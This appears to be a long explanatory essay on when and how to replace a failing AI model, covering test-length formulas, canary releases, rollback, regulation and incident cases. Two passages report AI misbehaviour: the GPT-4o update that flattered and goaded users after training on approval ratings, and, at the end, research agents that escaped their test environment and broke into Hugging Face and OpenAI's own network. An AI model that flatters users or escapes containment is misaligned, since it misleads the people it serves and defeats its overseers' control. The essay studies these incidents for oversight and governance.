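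None of these triggers would protect the triage network from an ordinary bad update. OpenAI's framework concerns dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. A supplier could correctly find that a new version leaves those risks unchanged even though it misranks 5% of a hospital's patients whom the old one ranked correctly. The hospital has to set its own triggers, such as a new version number or a shift in the answers to its daily test questions. It may also need a regulator's approval before it acts on the results.

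## Weighing speed against testing

Each extra day of testing makes the hospital network less likely to install a bad replacement, but it also keeps the failing model in use for another day. At some point, one more day of testing does more harm than it prevents. A short formula estimates when that happens.

### How long to test

Suppose the failing system does harm h each day. The replacement has probability p of containing a serious defect, which would do harm H if the network released it. Testers find such a defect at rate r, so its chance of escaping t days of tests is e^(−r·t). The total expected harm is:

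h·t + p·H·e^(−r·t)

The first term is the harm the failing system does during the tests. The second is the expected harm from a defect that the testers miss. Setting the derivative to zero gives the length of testing with the lowest total:

t* = ln(r·p·H / h) / r

This applies when r·p·H is greater than h. Otherwise even the first hours of testing do more harm than they prevent, and the network should switch at once.

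Take h = 1, H = 200, p = 0.1 and r = 0.5. If there is a defect, the testers have a 39% chance of finding it on the first day. The best test length is 4.6 days, or 9.2 days if a fallback cuts the daily harm to 0.1.

| Days of testing | Expected harm with the failing system in use | Expected harm with a fallback in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| 4.6 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7.6 | 1.3 |
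| 9.2 | 9.4 | 1.1 |
| 14 | 14.0 | 1.4 |

A safe fallback lets the network test for twice as long, which lowers the chance of releasing a defect from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. It also makes misjudging the length of testing matter less, since testing for two weeks instead of nine days adds only 0.3 to the total.

In the triage example, the failing model adds 90 errors a day and the simpler fallback adds 20. If one unit of harm stands for 90 errors, a serious defect would cause 18,000. Using the fallback increases the best test length from 4.6 to 7.6 days and reduces the expected extra errors from about 590 to 190. The ten-day test in the exposure-time example would be much too long without the fallback (about 910 errors) but nearly right with it (about 210).

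Nobody will know p or H precisely, but the length of the best test depends on their logarithm, so a bad guess changes it fairly little. If H is really 400, the best test is only 1.4 days longer, and stopping after 4.6 days raises the expected harm from 8.0 to 8.6. The quality of the tests matters more. If testers find defects twice as fast, the best test shortens to 3 days and the total harm falls from 6.6 to 4.0. If r is only 0.05, the tests find defects so slowly that the network should not wait for them.

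### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, a defect that testers find adds nothing to the expected total. In practice, the network has to repair the replacement or find another while the failing system keeps running. If that takes 10 days, the expected total rises from 6.6 to about 7.5, and the best test becomes very slightly shorter. If a sound candidate were 200 days away, finding the defect would not help, because the wait would do as much harm as the defect. A fallback also reduces the harm from this wait, which makes it easier for the network to reject a bad candidate.

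The formula also assumes that tests eventually find every defect. Suppose they miss a fifth of serious defects because nobody thought to test for them. Then 4 of the original 20 units of expected harm remain no matter how long the network tests.

The chance of a defect may depend on how rushed people are. According to a message on the security mailing list Bugtraq, attackers sometimes exploit a software flaw before the vendor knows about it, so the vendor rushes out a repair with less checking than usual. An emergency can therefore raise both h, which favors shorter testing, and p, which favors longer testing.

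Finally, the formula measures all harm on one scale. In their economic model of when organisations should install security updates, Ioannidis, Pym and Williams treat loss of confidentiality separately from loss of availability. A hospital might likewise measure the harm of misranking patients separately from the harm of hours without a ranking.

### Shadow tests, canary releases and automatic rollback

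Some defects escape every test on stored cases, so operators also try a new version on live traffic, in steps that limit how many people it can hurt.

A shadow test comes first. Within a day, the network would see whether the new model returned malformed answers, took ten seconds to reply or sent twice as many patients to level 1. The test puts no patients at risk because nobody acts on the new rankings, but for the same reason it can't show how nurses respond to them. Shadow tests are less informative for chatbots, because users reply to the old model's answer and the test can't show how the conversation would have continued from the new model's. An agent in a shadow test can't issue a real refund, so its later steps depend on a guess about what the refund system would have returned.

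A canary release uses the new version's answers for a small share of users. For the network, 1% of patients would be 100 a day. Suppose the new model got 1% of those cases wrong, as the old one did after the virus arrived. CUSUM would again need about 980 labelled cases to detect this, so the canary would have to run for about ten days even if doctors labelled every case.

Rare failures are much harder to catch. If a model fails once in 100,000 requests, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 canary requests is

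1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

By the 3/p rule, a canary would need about 300,000 requests to have a 95% chance of showing at least one failure of a kind that occurs once in 100,000 requests. After full release, a service with 100 million requests a day would have 1,000 such failures daily. A canary can also miss failures if its users differ from the wider population. If it runs in a hospital that treats few children, it will reveal little about how the model ranks children.

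If the canary goes well, the operator widens the release gradually. CrowdStrike, a security company, adopted this procedure after one of its updates crashed millions of computers. According to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new file that passes canary testing moves through successively larger groups of machines, called rings. After each step the company waits to collect measurements ("bake-in time") and rolls the file back if it finds a problem.

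A slow rollout leads to more errors when the old model is failing, because everyone who hasn't been moved to the new model still depends on the old one. Suppose the triage network gives the new model 1% of patients for two days, 10% for the next two, and 50% for the two after that. Over those six days, the old model handles the equivalent of nearly five full days of patients and makes about 430 extra errors. If the simpler fallback handles those patients instead, it makes about 96.

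Automatic rollback saves the time people would take to decide. Engineers set limits in advance, such as malformed answers in 0.5% of requests, and the software restores the previous version when the new one exceeds them. This works only for faults the software can measure immediately. A wrong ranking that doctors discover a week later won't trigger a rollback, and rolling back won't bring back a patient who has already gone home. Rollback also requires a previous version that works. When the network is replacing a failing model, the previous version is the one that failed, so the engineers should set the software to switch to the fallback instead.

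### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o on a small number of users before launch, but the released version still had a serious fault. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

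The standard tests generally looked good before the launch. In the small A/B test, which compared two versions on live users, people seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so a model trained partly to earn such ratings was likely to do well. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but some of them were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy. The release checks didn't test for it either. OpenAI had to weigh the good results against a few people's unease, and it chose to launch the model.

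OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as OpenAI wanted. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began a full rollback. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Free users got the old version back first, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 29 April that paying users would follow later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a few days' exposure could affect many of them.

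The previous version wasn't failing, so further delay would have harmed users little, and the formula justified a long test. But more days of the same tests would probably not have found the fault, because none of them measured it and r was therefore close to zero. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates before launch. Their written comments may reveal problems that a count of ratings hides, although volunteers may also enjoy flattery and so not report it.

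### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

In July 2024, CrowdStrike had a careful release procedure for its security software but did not use it for its fastest kind of update. The company tested new program code extensively, then released it to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. To respond quickly to new attacks, the company also sent customers small files of detection rules, without a staged release.

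At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a routine update containing a faulty file that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated that the update had affected about 8.5 million devices, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports. These were under 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines. Many were stuck restarting, and withdrawing the file alone did not fix them. Ten days later, on 29 July, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

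The fault had been there since February. The new type of rule could check 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. All the tests, and the four earlier releases of such rules, had used a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never looked for the missing value. One of the July rules required a real comparison, so the program tried to read the missing value and the computer crashed. CrowdStrike's checking software had approved the file because it was also written on the assumption that there were 21 values. The company relied on that software, on a stress test from March and on the earlier successful releases instead of testing the new rules in the program that would run them.

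Under the formula, CrowdStrike should have tested first. The release was routine, so a short delay would probably have done little harm, while a defect could reach millions of machines at once. Testing would also have been quick. A crash is obvious within minutes, unlike flattery, which can pass for good service, so a canary release to a few hundred computers would very probably have exposed the defect.

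The faulty file contained ordinary detection rules, which CrowdStrike distinguishes from the AI models in its product. An AI operator could still make the same mistake by testing each new model thoroughly but sending prompt changes straight to users. The outdated instructions that led Grok to praise Hitler reached the public through such a change.

### The case for small, frequent changes

One answer to such failures is to release smaller changes more often. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has long argued that this makes software safer as well as faster to improve. If a team releases changes one at a time and something breaks, the cause is usually obvious and easy to undo, whereas a team that releases 50 at once has to work out which one was responsible. Frequent releases also give the team regular practice.

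DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. It measures speed by how often teams release software, how long a change takes to reach users and how quickly a team recovers from a failed release. It measures instability by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to incidents. Of the seven groups into which DORA sorted respondents, two, with 40% of the total, did well on both speed and stability, so DORA calls the trade-off between them "a myth".

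The survey shows that speed and stability can go together. It doesn't show that a team will become more stable if it speeds up, because skilled teams with good automated tests may do better at both. Another 15% of respondents belonged to a group that released software slowly but kept it stable. The results also depend on how people describe their own teams. DORA also describes one unstable group inconsistently, first rating its speed as low and then citing it as an example of speed without stability.

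The same survey contains evidence against relying on quick repairs. People who used AI more reported faster delivery but also more instability. In DORA's 2024 survey, each 25% increase in AI use was associated with an estimated 7.2% increase in instability. Some engineers think the added instability is acceptable because AI also helps them fix faults sooner. DORA checked whether instability did less damage among people who used more AI and found no evidence that it did. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. These findings are about using AI to write software, not about replacing models, but an argument for agility that relies on fast repairs alone has the same problem.

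Checking changes can also take longer when people produce them faster. Harvard researchers analysed records from over 700 software companies. After programming agents arrived, the amount of code grew by 30% on average, but the time from submitting a change to merging it into the main code rose by 49%, according to UA.News' *Study*. The number of releases did not rise significantly.

According to @IT's *AI支援開発で「伸びるチーム」「崩れるチーム」を分ける7つの能力、Googleが分析* (2026), DORA's remedy includes working in small batches, because people struggle to review or test the large blocks of code that AI easily produces. It also includes saving versions frequently and having a dependable way to roll back. On this view, frequent releases are safe only for teams that already have these supporting practices in place.

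### The case for waiting

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, reach nearly the opposite advice for people who install other companies' software. A patch is a small update that repairs a flaw. An administrator who installs it at once may find that it breaks something. One who waits may be attacked through the flaw. They advise installing the patch as soon as

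p_fail(t) · cost of a bad patch + cost of installing it ≤ p_breach(t) · cost of a break-in

Here t is the time since the vendor released the patch. The chance that the patch is bad, p_fail, falls over time because other people install it and report problems. The chance of a break-in, p_breach, rises at first as attackers learn about the flaw and share tools for exploiting it. The administrator only has to wait for the risk of a defect to fall, whereas the operator in the testing formula has to work to reduce it.

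To estimate p_fail, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from a public list of security flaws. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20, or 18%. Half of the bad patches were found within 17.5 days, but one took 500. Three of the replacement patches were faulty too. The rate at which problems appeared seemed to drop after about 10 days and again after about 30, so Beattie and colleagues suggest installing patches at one of those times.

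Those two dates are rough because they rest on only 20 bad patches, and Beattie and colleagues concede that the apparent turning points could be due to chance in their sample. They could not measure p_breach, which varies between organisations. They also left out services that an administrator can switch off without much disruption, so their advice applies to people without a good fallback. Shostack, a co-author, summarised the result more loosely on a mailing list, saying that vendors replace about one patch in six, mostly within about 30 days.

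Waiting also works only if other administrators install the patch first. If every administrator waited ten days, a ten-day-old patch would have no better record than a new one. Beattie and colleagues mention this in a footnote and say they don't expect everyone to take their advice.

### Which conditions hold for AI models

The argument for small changes partly depends on their having small effects, which is often not the case in neural networks. The National Academies committee calls the networks' behaviour discontinuous, meaning that a slight alteration to the input can greatly change the output. The prompt is part of the input, so editing one line of it may have a large effect. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle.

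Changing one thing at a time still helps engineers find the cause of a fault, and it would have made the GPT-4o problem easier to trace. But each new version needs its own test. The network's non-inferiority test takes more than six days of traffic, so the network could not use it to check a new model every day. Small, frequent changes therefore suit the parts of the harness that engineers can test in minutes, such as the code that pages a doctor. It is better to change the model or the prompt less often, one at a time where possible, and to run a full test after each change.

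Waiting to adopt a new model works when many other people use it. OpenAI learned within about two days that its update was behaving badly, so a company that waited ten days before adopting a similar release could have read about the problem first. But other users will find only the faults that affect them. Programmers who complain about a new model's coding won't notice that it misranks patients with chest pain. An operator that lets others go first still needs to test the model on its own cases.

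Waiting also has to be possible. The network can wait if it has pinned the old version and the supplier still runs it. ChatGPT's users could not wait in April 2025, because OpenAI changed the model for them without announcing the update in advance.

How long to wait depends on the reason for the change. If the new model is merely better than an old one that works well, the network loses little by waiting a month. If someone has published a way to manipulate the old model, the network should act sooner, because the danger grows as more people learn of it, just as it does with an unpatched flaw. In the virus example, the network has to do its own testing, because other operators' experience with an ordinary new model won't help unless their patients have the virus too.

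### Premature release

A common objection to agility is that it encourages carelessness. A developer that knows it can withdraw a bad model within hours may release models before testing them properly.

The formula supports this objection more than one might expect. Suppose fast rollback cuts the harm of a released defect from 200 to 40. The best length of test then falls from 4.6 days to 1.4, and the chance of releasing a defect rises from 1% to 5%. Total expected harm still falls, from 6.6 to 3.4. But the expected harm from released defects stays at 2, because at the best stopping point it equals h/r whatever the value of H, so the whole reduction comes from replacing the failing system sooner.

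That trade-off is good for the triage network's patients, since the failing model harms them too. It is worse when no model is failing and h is only the revenue a company loses by launching later. The company then benefits from the time saved, while users face as much expected harm from defects as before. The problem grows if the company bears only part of that harm. If H is its original 200 and the company bears a tenth of it, r·p·H falls to 1 for the company, equal to h, and the company does best not to test at all.

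Defenders of agility can reply that developers also release faulty products when correction is slow. Beattie and colleagues found many faulty patches from vendors who had no easy way to recall them, and blamed poor quality control. If a faulty release will happen anyway, people are better off when someone can withdraw it quickly. Slow correction might make a developer more careful, but it would also leave users exposed for longer whenever a fault got through.

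The two cases from 2024 and 2025 don't show whether the ease of correcting problems made the companies more willing to release. OpenAI says it launched because of positive signals from users in the trial, and CrowdStrike says it released its update because it trusted earlier checks. Neither cites ease of correction as a reason, though a company would be unlikely to publicize that. OpenAI does say that its tests will sometimes lag behind what it learns from real use, and that it will keep moving quickly to fix problems. That policy is reasonable for faults nobody could have anticipated, but it wouldn't justify skipping a test that already exists.

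An organisation can reduce the temptation to cut testing by setting its release tests before it knows how urgent the next change will be, and by giving the power to waive them to someone who doesn't benefit from an early launch. It should rely on rollback to justify shorter testing only where rollback would limit the harm. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file in 78 minutes, but its customers needed days to recover. The organisation can also record every rollback as a failed release, as DORA's measure of instability does. If the share of failed releases rises once rollback becomes easy, staff can check whether they are testing less and who is being harmed.

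## Rules on changing a system after approval

Regulators approve an AI system based on tests of a particular version. If the law requires new approval for every change, a system with a known fault may stay in use while officials review the repair. But if manufacturers are free to change anything after approval, they can sell a different version from the one that was approved.

Suppose the triage network's software counts as a medical device and the regulator takes 90 days to review each change. After the virus arrives, the failing model would make 8,100 extra errors during the review. The simpler fallback would make 1,800 in that time, but the network could use it only if the regulator had already approved it.

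*Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that one-time approval does not suit medical AI, because models learn from new data after they go on sale. Many models do not learn while in use, but the same problem arises when engineers retrain them.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve certain future changes to a device when it approves the device itself. To request this, the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes and explains how the manufacturer will test each one. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the FDA's advice on using these plans for AI, and the current edition dates from August 2025. The plans are optional, as FDA officials stressed in *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers.

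A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, states what each change is for and how it should affect performance. It also specifies whether people or software will make the change, how often, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving results for a subgroup of the device's existing patients.

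The device must keep its intended use. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer needs a new review before it deploys a model that uses data from patients outside the intended population. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes the rule as looser than this, allowing slight changes in intended use such as a new group of patients.

The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer sets the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data, generally by taking them from different hospitals. It compares the new version with both the current version and the original device, which guards against small losses adding up over several updates. If the new version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it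 must record the result and leave the change out. The FDA also suggests deciding in advance when to roll an update back.

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. It covers the whole device, including functions that the manufacturer doesn't intend to change.

Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can release a listed change without another review, provided it follows the protocol and the new version passes. Otherwise the manufacturer will probably need to make a new submission. Departing from the plan can make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can then seek to seize it or stop its sale. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too.

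### An X-ray device under a plan

The FDA illustrates the rules with six invented devices (also described in the law firm Ballard Spahr's 2025 summary of the current edition). One checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and flags suspicious images for a radiologist to read first. Its plan allows the manufacturer to add compatible X-ray machines and to retrain the model to raise its sensitivity, the share of misplaced tubes it detects.

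The FDA leaves the target figures blank, so suppose the manufacturer wants to raise sensitivity from 80% to 90%. It retrains the model and tests it on new images that include 100 misplaced tubes, of which the model finds 90. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 83% to 94%. This is good evidence that the model beats 80%, but it doesn't show that the true figure is at least 90%. The model passes if the plan requires only evidence that it beats 80%, but fails if the plan requires evidence that it reaches 90%, so the manufacturer has to choose between these requirements before it sees the results.

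In the FDA's example, the retrained model passes and works equally well on the new machines. The manufacturer updates the label, documents the change and releases the new version without another review.

The manufacturer then uses the same images to train the model to detect pneumothorax (collapsed lung). The new function is as accurate as the feeding-tube function, but it needs a new submission because the plan doesn't mention it. Missing a collapsed lung has different consequences from missing a misplaced tube, so equal accuracy doesn't make the two functions equally safe.

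Even a listed change can fall outside a plan. In another example, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model as planned but has to use a different reference standard (the way of deciding which answers are right), so it needs a new submission. This restriction could matter in a real failure. If doctors redefined sepsis, a plan whose protocol used the old definition would not cover retraining on the new one.

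### How manufacturers use these plans

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, of which only 28 (17%) had a plan. Fifteen of the 28 were for radiology. The FDA didn't finish its guidance until December 2024, so the share may have risen since. By mid-2025 the total number of authorised AI devices had passed 1,247, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, but the 2024 figures don't show how many of them have plans.

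A count of plans also doesn't show how many updates manufacturers have made under them or whether patients benefited. One manufacturer used its plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). It also had to perform no worse than the previous version, within a margin, for subgroups of patients. Checking subgroups is stricter than checking only an overall average, but it doesn't rule out negative flips.

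Outsiders may struggle to judge whether a device's test data represent its patients. Of the 168 public summaries from 2024, 77 reported at least one of the patients' sex, race or ethnicity, and only 26 reported race or ethnicity. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes and tests, but manufacturers may leave out trade secrets.

The plans also leave a gap when a language model grades candidate updates. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance sets no accuracy standard for models used this way. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the agency suggested that manufacturers could rerun benchmarks after a change, and asked how to evaluate a supervising AI agent. It did not specify what evidence should support an update selected by a language model. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*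 proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each such update, but acknowledges that nobody has tested whether its proposals are feasible or beneficial.

### Substantial modification in EU law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, including those for emergency triage, to complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, and to complete a new one after a "substantial modification". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a change is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 43* page states that the new assessment is required even if the same customer keeps using the system.

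Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning need no new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and the first assessment covered them. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page mentions only systems that adapt automatically. But the definition of a substantial modification excludes any change foreseen or planned in the first assessment, so a provider could argue that planned retraining by engineers needs no new assessment either.

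CERRE, a research centre on regulation, finds it unclear how the rules apply to several common updates. In one example, an employer regularly retrains a recruitment system on the past year's applications, which may slightly change how well it works for different groups. In another, the supplier replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one. CERRE wants the Commission to publish criteria and lists of examples, as EU authorities have done for medical software. Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from clearer rules, are among the members that supported or contributed to CERRE's project. The author takes sole responsibility for the conclusions.

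A planned update to one system can also cause problems in another that nobody has changed. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the scores to set the sensitivity of its alarms afterwards. Suppose an update makes the first system more accurate on average and moves 50 of 1,000 patients from high risk to low risk. The second system will now warn staff about those 50 only after a larger deterioration. Any of them who needed the earlier warning are worse off, although neither system has undergone a substantial modification. The FDA's impact assessment covers the rest of the same device, so it might also miss a problem in another manufacturer's system.

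Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

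Under Article 111 of the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the new duties begin is exempt from them until someone significantly changes its design, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. This gives some providers a reason to leave an ageing model as it is, even if a newer one would make fewer mistakes.

### Duties to correct and withdraw

Once these duties apply, a provider with reason to think that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, as appropriate, under Article 20. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall covers systems that customers already have. Article 26 requires a hospital with reason to think a system poses a risk to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

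The Act doesn't guarantee that the hospital will have anything else to use. Article 15 lets providers make a system robust through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans", but doesn't require a backup in every case. The duty to act immediately can also conflict with the rule on substantial modification. A provider might disable a faulty triage model within an hour and retrain it within a week, then have to complete a new assessment before hospitals could use the repaired version. A fallback covered by the first assessment would let hospitals keep ranking patients in the meantime.

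Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) adds deadlines for the first report, but they do not cover repairs. The report is due within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health.

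A developer that has signed the code commits to act if it finds a model's risks unacceptable, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access, or withdrawing or recalling the model. It must then reassess the risks before proceeding. The code covers large-scale risks, so it would not help a hospital whose supplier's latest update misranked a few more patients.

### Software updates in vehicles

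Vehicle regulators have had longer to deal with products that change after sale. UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, requires a carmaker to have its procedure for managing software updates certified. The certificate lasts up to three years. Before releasing an update, the carmaker must determine whether it affects anything the authorities approved and, if it does, go back to them. An identification number links the approved functions to their software, so inspectors can check whether a car has an approved version.

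Regulation 156 also requires that a car be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if a remote update fails or stops halfway. If installing an update could make driving unsafe, the carmaker must ensure that nobody can drive the car until the installation finishes. An FDA plan gives advance approval to particular changes, whereas Regulation 156 mainly certifies that the carmaker can manage changes and recognise which ones need approval.

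The United States does not use this approval system. Carmakers certify their own vehicles and must recall them if they find a safety defect, but they can often carry out the recall by remote update. In October 2021, Tesla released a test version of its driver-assistance software that could make cars brake unexpectedly. The company returned cars to an earlier version, sent out a corrected one within about a day, and filed a recall covering 11,704 vehicles. By 29 October, all but 17 had received the corrected version.

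An update that reaches users quickly may still not fix the problem. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to add warnings and controls to Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, because drivers could misuse it. The following April, after crashes involving cars that had received the update, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. A carmaker can know within days how many cars have an update, but it may take months to learn whether the update prevents crashes.

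### Who may stop a model

Rules on approval help only if someone inside the organisation has the authority to act. *AI incident response plans*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, includes questions about whether employees know who can decide to pause operations and whether they have practised the procedure. NIST's MANAGE 2.4 also calls for assigned responsibilities, but each organisation must decide who is responsible and what evidence they need.

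The triage network can work out how sure its staff need to be before they switch to the fallback. If q is the probability that the main model is failing, keeping it causes an average of 90q extra errors a day. The fallback causes 20 whether or not the main model is failing. Switching is better when

90q > 20, so q > 22%

The doctor on call should therefore be allowed to switch even when the model is probably working properly.

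Bringing a repaired model back requires more confidence. Suppose one more day of testing would show whether the repair worked. If the repair is sound, waiting adds 20 errors. If it isn't and the network restores the model at once, staff may need another 5 days to notice and 1 to decide, during which the model makes 420 more errors than the fallback would. Waiting is better if the chance of a bad repair, q, exceeds about 4.5%, because 420q is then greater than 20(1 − q). If testing took longer or gave a less certain answer, the network could accept a somewhat higher risk.

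The network could divide authority as follows:

| Decision | Who may take it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Send one ward's patients to nurses | The senior nurse on duty | One dangerous ranking that the nurse can't explain |
| Switch the whole network to the fallback | The doctor on call, or software at a set alarm threshold | At least about a 22% chance that the model is failing |
| Restore a repaired model | The medical director, after a review by someone who did not make the repair | Less than about a 5% chance that the fault remains, and any approval the law requires |

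Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly in an emergency, but the figures show that staff should not need the same proof to stop a model as to restore it. IAPP likewise recommends that before putting a model back into service, the organisation test extensively for the harm that caused the incident and check other systems that depend on the model.

A rehearsal should test the decision to switch to the fallback as well as the switch itself. The network could stage an alarm at 3 a.m. on a Sunday when the medical director is unreachable, give the doctor on call incomplete evidence, and time the response. In the virus example, the fallback makes 70 fewer errors a day than the failing model, so cutting the decision time from a day to an hour would prevent about 67 errors. The network should also rehearse switching back, since staff may not know who has to sign off on it.

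In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed an early framework for developers of frontier models, with stages for preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a later paper from the same institute, summarises the framework's possible responses as restricting certain users, limiting how often people can use a model, removing features, banning particular uses, or shutting the model down. A developer can combine these, so it doesn't have to choose between leaving a dangerous model untouched and cutting off every customer. O'Brien and colleagues also discuss why companies may hesitate, including the harm to their own business and the difficulty of coordinating with others.

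Lawmakers and companies have since adopted parts of this approach. The EU code commits signatories to assign responsibility for severe risks, report incidents and restrict or withdraw a model where necessary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They generally have 15 days to report such an incident to the state, but must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither the code nor the California law requires a developer to keep a tested replacement ready for its customers.

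### Too loose or too narrow

Critics can argue that approval in advance is too loose, because the manufacturer runs the tests, judges the results and releases a version that no regulator has seen. Defenders can reply that the regulator has reviewed the tests and pass marks, and that the manufacturer risks penalties for departing from them. Advance approval works best for faults that the tests measure, so regulators could ask for plans that limit negative flips, especially those that would cause serious harm, as well as average error.

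Others may find the plans too narrow, because a manufacturer can list only the changes it foresees and an urgent failure may require a different one. The virus might require new inputs, a new reference standard or a different supplier's model. A plan can cover more changes if its tests are more thorough, as the FDA acknowledges, but a plan that allowed "any better model" would bring back the first problem. CERRE points out that EU providers face a similar choice when they decide how broadly to define the first assessment.

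An approved fallback is therefore more useful against unforeseen failures than a broader plan. Recertification was slow after the Pentagon removed Claude, and other organisations may also wait a long time if they start approving a replacement only when they need one.

A faster review of the changed parts could also help. CERRE notes that EU product guidance already lets manufacturers reuse tests of aspects of a product that a modification doesn't affect. That can save months when engineers replace a screen or correct a unit of measurement, but much less time when they replace a neural network, because they usually can't show which behaviours have stayed the same.

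## Failures that replacement cannot stop in time

An operator with good monitoring, an approved fallback and fast switching may still be unable to prevent some kinds of harm. An AI agent may do its damage before anyone reacts, or the damage may be permanent. The fault may go unnoticed. Other people may hold copies of the model, or the model may interfere with its own replacement. The operator has to put protections against these failures in place before the model goes into use.

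### Harm that outpaces the response

The triage model does its harm at a steady rate, so halving exposure time halves the extra errors. An agent that can take actions on its own may do far more in the same time. A rough upper limit is:

greatest harm = actions allowed per minute × harm per action × minutes of exposure

Suppose the hospital network lets an agent text former patients about their medicines, and a fault makes the agent text the wrong doses. If it can send 1,000 messages a minute and staff stop it after 20 minutes, up to 20,000 patients receive wrong instructions. If the software allows only 10 messages a minute, at most 200 do. Without that limit, staff would have to stop the agent within 12 seconds to keep the number that low.

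In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
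| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 19 | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation, and staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 | OpenAI connects the agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI (2026) reports that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its systems and begun containment by the time the two companies' teams were in contact. Stopping the model therefore came too late to protect Hugging Face, but it still mattered to OpenAI, because the agents had been attacking OpenAI's own network since 13 July. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible.

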